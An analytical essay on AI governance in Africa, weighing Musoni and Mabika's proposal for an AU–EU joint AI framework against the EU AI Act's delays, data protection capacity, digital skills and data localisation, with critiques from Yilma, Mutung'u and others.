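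*Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa*, by the South African think tank Cenfri, questions whether African countries should have copied the European model of data protection at all, with one law for every sector and a dedicated authority to enforce it. Cenfri argues that policymakers adopted the model reflexively, for fear of losing digital trade and foreign investment, and doubts that the model's demands on staff and money suit African conditions. If Cenfri is right, shared experts would support an institution that many countries can't afford.

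That is a fair challenge to anyone who, like Musoni, puts data protection authorities at the centre of AI governance, but it comes rather late. Most African countries now have an authority, and the rules in the free trade area's digital trade protocol follow the European approach. For those countries, the practical choice is between a weak regulator and a stronger one. The objection has more force in the 17 countries without a working authority, which could still give the task to an existing body. Musoni may have become more flexible about this, since the commentary with Mabika calls for building the capacity of "data protection authorities or AI offices".

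### Skills

In January 2024 Musoni expected a surge of training in digital and AI skills. Senegal had promised to train 90,000 people in data science by 2028, and South Africa was piloting coding and AI as subjects in primary schools. Musoni considered such efforts too small and called for wider programmes for different groups in society. Musoni wanted AI to be part of existing training in digital skills, data protection and cybersecurity, rather than taught in stand-alone courses.

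By October 2025, AI-specific training was "only emerging", according to a review of digital skills programmes by Van der Meer and colleagues. One of the few examples they gave was Zimbabwe's programme, which has modules on data science, AI and programming.

Africa still needs far more digital training. Twelve of the twenty countries with the lowest digital skills in the world are in Africa, and a 2020 estimate said 650 million African workers would need digital training or retraining by 2030. Kenya aims to teach digital literacy to 20 million people by 2032, Ghana wants more than a million "AI-ready" young people by 2033, and a South African scheme provides for basic lessons for more than 20,000 citizens. With Senegal's 90,000, the total is about 21 million, or roughly 3% of the 650 million. This sum is crude because the programmes teach different things over different periods, and it consists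 mostly of targets rather than people already trained.

The AU has set far larger targets before. Its 2020 digital transformation strategy called for online courses in digital security and privacy to reach 300 million Africans a year by 2025. In it, the AU classed AI as an advanced skill for specialists. General-purpose chatbots have since made that classification obsolete. Van der Meer and colleagues cite a survey in which 42% of Kenyan internet users over 16 used ChatGPT. In April 2025, Meta added its AI assistant to WhatsApp in several African countries, where pupils already use it for homework.

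This strengthens Musoni's case for teaching AI as part of general digital skills. Many people now use AI on a phone long before they study it in a course, and they first need to know when its answers are wrong and what happens to the information they type in. Van der Meer and colleagues could find no reliable data on whether AI is more common in private schools than in state schools, or in towns than in rural areas, so an education ministry that wanted to widen its programmes would have little evidence for deciding where to begin.

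## Writing AI rules with Europe: Musoni's proposal and the objections

In the January 2024 briefing note, Musoni predicted that the EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, would shape African AI governance "directly or indirectly". The Act would bind African companies that sell in Europe. It might also influence African laws through the Brussels effect, as the GDPR had done with data protection. Musoni thought African AI companies and multinationals would probably lobby governments for laws that mirror the Act, since companies selling in both markets would find one set of rules easier to follow than two. Musoni also expected pressure from inside Africa, because nearly 20 countries were about to hold elections and AI could spread disinformation.

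### The AI Act in Africa

The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market even if they are based elsewhere. Musoni noted that the Act also applies when the provider and user are both outside the EU but someone uses the system's output inside it. A Nairobi company therefore has to comply if it sells recruitment software to a Berlin employer, or if it runs the software itself and sends the employer a shortlist, but not if its customers and results stay in Kenya.

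Half of Musoni's forecast has held up. Kenya and Ethiopia have drafted AI bills that follow the EU's risk-based approach, as the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u write in Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026). Pollicy (2025), a Ugandan civic technology organisation, also sees the Brussels effect in the similarities among African national AI strategies.

There is much less evidence for lobbying. Yilma and Mutung'u do not mention it and point instead to a long habit of transplanting European law. Chatham House suggests that states may choose to follow the Act to gain access to European markets. A government could also adopt a risk-based law because the AU's own strategy recommends one.

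The EU has meanwhile changed the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would delay the rules for high-risk systems. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

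One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The two European bodies responsible for writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. An African parliament has a more practical reason to be cautious about copying the high-risk rules now, which is that no European regulator has yet enforced them.

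### What Musoni and Mabika propose

Musoni and Mabika's commentary is undated. It discusses the AU–EU summit of 24 and 25 November 2025, and ECDPM was advertising the commentary by 25 January 2026, so it appeared between those dates. They write that the omnibus had "postponed" large parts of the Act, although the omnibus was still a proposal. They worry that the delay makes the Act less useful to African countries hoping to learn from it.

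Musoni and Mabika call the summit declaration weak and "largely aspirational". They object that it ignores the AU's main frameworks on AI and data, and risks such as algorithmic bias, job losses and exploitative uses of data. The text of the Council of the European Union's *Joint Declaration* (2025) largely supports their criticism. In the paragraph on digital policy, leaders welcomed the AU's older digital transformation strategy but did not mention the AI strategy. The only clause on AI is about "human-centric and trustworthy" systems that respect intellectual property. In the preceding paragraph, leaders promised at least 100 million Africans access to clean electricity by 2030, but the AI clause has no target or deadline. The permanent follow-up mechanism that China Daily reported will therefore have little to monitor on AI.

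Musoni and Mabika prefer the African Union's *Joint communique* (2025), which AU and EU foreign ministers issued on 21 May 2025, and interpret it as a commitment to align AI governance on the basis of shared values. The ministers agreed to cooperate on human-centric AI, digital governance frameworks and a secure African data market, according to ENA's *AU-EU Ministerial Meeting Reaffirms Commitments to Peace, Sustainable Dev't and Inclusive Multilateralism*. This agreement concerns rules, but it is only an agreement to cooperate, and heads of state agreed to less six months later. Musoni and Mabika want the two unions to agree a roadmap with milestones for developing and harmonising their AI rules.

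The joint framework would combine the EU's regulatory experience with the AU strategy's focus on development, and take its broader ethical principles from UNESCO's recommendation on AI. It would also include ubuntu, which South Africa and the AU had just got into a G20 leaders' declaration. African governments would set their own agenda and adapt only the European elements that suited them.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect, in which the EU sets the global standard, with "experimentalist" governance, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators around the world cooperate more openly. Musoni and Mabika are closer to the experimentalist view. In the briefing note, Musoni had treated the Act mainly as a "useful reference point" for African lawmakers. The later commentary proposed that Europe adapt as well.

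### A biometric system under the joint framework

Musoni and Mabika set out three principles: support local AI models, infrastructure and datasets; strengthen the institutions that hold AI users to account; and assess the risks of high-risk systems, such as biometric identification. They do not work through a case, but one could be a Ghanaian company that builds a system to compare faces on the cameras at an Accra bus station with a police list of wanted people.

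The company would first need African data. Musoni and Mabika want local datasets to reduce bias and dependence on foreign technology, which they discuss under the heading "digital colonialism". If 50,000 people use the station each day and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand, police will get 50 false matches a day. Training on more African faces might reduce that to five. But a system that recognises Africans more accurately is also a better surveillance tool, so people could still object to the police having it.

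That question belongs in a fundamental rights impact assessment, which Musoni and Mabika recommend for such systems. Before using the cameras, the police would have to explain who goes on the list, how long they keep images of everyone else, and what happens to a traveller they stop by mistake. They would also have to show that ordinary policing could not do the job. A data protection authority or AI office would then need the expertise to check the answers and the independence to refuse permission, so the assessment is worth little without stronger institutions.

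The EU goes further than an assessment here. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions. The company could not sell the same system to most European police forces for that purpose, but the Act does not stop police in Accra from using it. Musoni and Mabika praise the Act as a model for limiting AI to what is "legally necessary", but they do not say whether the joint framework should include this ban. It probably should if it is to protect Africans from mass surveillance, because the AU strategy proposes no specific limit on facial recognition.

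The company might still sell Europeans a version for searching recorded footage, which would be a high-risk system. Musoni and Mabika suggest entering the EU market through regulatory sandboxes, where the company could fix what fails and collect evidence that its product meets EU requirements. This is a new purpose for sandboxes in Musoni's work, since the 2023 version was meant to help African regulators learn.

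The sandbox could be a real help to a small exporter, but Musoni and Mabika don't say who would run it or whether European authorities would accept results from an African sandbox. If they didn't, the company would have to repeat the work in Europe, where each member state has until August 2027 to get at least one AI sandbox running.

### Whose data law, and where the data goes

The two unions also have older disputes over data to settle. Musoni and Mabika write that European companies in Africa have put GDPR compliance ahead of local law, in effect bypassing African regulators. This matters even where the GDPR is stricter. If a European company stored the bus station's images and dealt only with its home regulator, a traveller in Accra might have to complain to a regulator in Europe. Musoni and Mabika name no companies, so it is hard to judge how common the practice is.

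The other dispute is about where data may go. The EU favours letting data cross borders with strong protection, while many African states want to keep control of data at home for economic and security reasons. In the University of Oxford interview, Musoni described digital sovereignty as covering a country's data "regardless of where this data is hosted". On that view, a government doesn't need to keep every server at home. Musoni said people in Africa often confuse sovereignty with data localisation, a requirement to store data inside the country.

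African governments disagree on this. Musoni contrasted Ghana, which lets data leave without requiring local storage, with Zambia, which has strict storage rules. The imaginary company in Accra could use a data centre abroad, but might need to store data in Zambia if it expanded there. Musoni expected countries to keep building their own data centres while becoming more open to sharing data, partly because of the continental free trade area.

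Musoni's distinction is right, but it can make localisation look more mistaken than it is. A government may have a legal right to data on a foreign server and still struggle to get it during a dispute. *Digital Sovereignty in Africa*, a policy brief that cites Musoni's work, recommends keeping sensitive government data, such as electoral information, in the country. A joint framework could allow this and still let ordinary commercial data cross borders.

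Musoni and Mabika want AI rules written with Europe to draw on the AU Data Policy Framework and share the benefits of data fairly. iAfrica reports a more specific proposal to give Africans a part in the GDPR's adequacy process, through which the EU decides whether another country protects data well enough to receive it freely from Europe. This proposal would be a good test of whether the EU wants to write rules jointly, because the EU would have to share a decision it now makes alone.

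### The case against copying Europe

Yilma and Mutung'u agree that Africa needs AI laws and do not think the EU's approach is wrong in itself. Their first worry is that an AI act would go unenforced, as many data protection laws already do.

They also doubt that European rules fit Africa. The EU wrote its laws for mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. Yilma and Mutung'u want African lawmakers to start by asking how companies and governments use AI in Africa, who controls the data and who suffers when a system is wrong. One of their examples is automated content moderation, which works poorly in African languages, a problem that legislators might easily miss if they started from European risk categories.

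The proposal addresses the objection about enforcement reasonably well, because it treats stronger regulators as part of the framework. It does less to address whether European rules would fit African conditions. Musoni and Mabika say Africa should borrow selectively, but most of the regulatory tools they name are European: the high-risk category, the rights assessment, and a sandbox for proving compliance with EU law. Africa would contribute mainly values, development priorities and data policy. Negotiators who began with that division could easily end up with EU rules and African values such as ubuntu mentioned only in the preamble.

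Yilma and Mutung'u want governments to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare until better rules exist. Musoni and Mabika do not propose one. A moratorium would be easier to enforce than a rights assessment, since an inspector would only need to find out whether a clinic was using a banned tool. But Ethiopia and Rwanda have already used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, and under a moratorium a clinic with no specialist might have no screening at all, which would be a serious loss if the AI works.

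The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, goes much further and calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism". It says the EU uses economic pressure to force its rules on other countries. Chatham House, by contrast, sees no sign that the EU will coerce African states into adopting its AI rules. The Center advises against wholesale copying and recommends shaping AI rules through regional cooperation, which is compatible with much of what Musoni and Mabika want.

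### Money and bargaining power

Musoni and Mabika would build the framework partly through existing European programmes that support digital projects in Africa, such as the D4D Hub and Team Europe Initiatives. They do not explain how African governments would stop the funder from choosing the priorities. The AU Data Policy Framework shows why this is a concern. Musoni said in the Oxford interview that the EU worked with the AU on it, and the policy framework's position on local storage matches Europe's preference. Musoni shares that position, and African officials may well have reached it themselves, but an outsider can't easily tell. A jointly written AI framework would raise the same doubt.

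Even the research on cooperation often has a European partner. The Nairobi organisation Lawyers Hub worked with France's development agency on a study of Africa–Europe AI governance, launched in May 2026, according to TechTrendsKE's *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa’s Growing Influence in AI Policy* (2026). The proposals iAfrica reported include a $200 million fund for African AI governance over five years. Split evenly, the fund would give each of the AU's 55 members about $730,000 a year. That would pay for a useful team of specialists in many countries, but their independence would depend on who controlled the fund.

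The AU's weak bargaining position is harder to fix. Sidney (2026) argues in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* that Africa's main risk is "governance without power". Rules bind large technology companies when a government controls something they need, such as a market, public contracts, data or infrastructure. Sidney therefore recommends shared procurement standards and collective bargaining with foreign suppliers. For example, if several governments refused to buy facial recognition without a rights assessment, suppliers would have a commercial reason to arrange one.

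There are some signs of growing African influence. *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance* (African Business, 2026) reports that a quarter of the countries taking part in AI work at ISO, the international standards organisation, are now African. But sitting on a committee does not give a country control over its decisions, and two European bodies are writing the standards that matter most for compliance with the AI Act.

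Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, is more hopeful about the AU's role and sees the AI strategy as a way for African states to agree on priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages. But Spiniello acknowledges that control over infrastructure and agendas remains concentrated elsewhere, even when many countries can attend the talks.

Musoni and Mabika call for a unified African approach, which would help. Because the AU has little influence on its own, they also propose that it write a framework with the EU, which could become a global reference. That might work against American or Chinese companies, but it gives the AU no extra leverage over the EU. In 2023 Musoni urged governments to bargain with access to Africa's market. The commentary would be stronger if it had applied that advice to Europe, for instance by proposing that European companies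 must comply with African data law to be eligible for public contracts.
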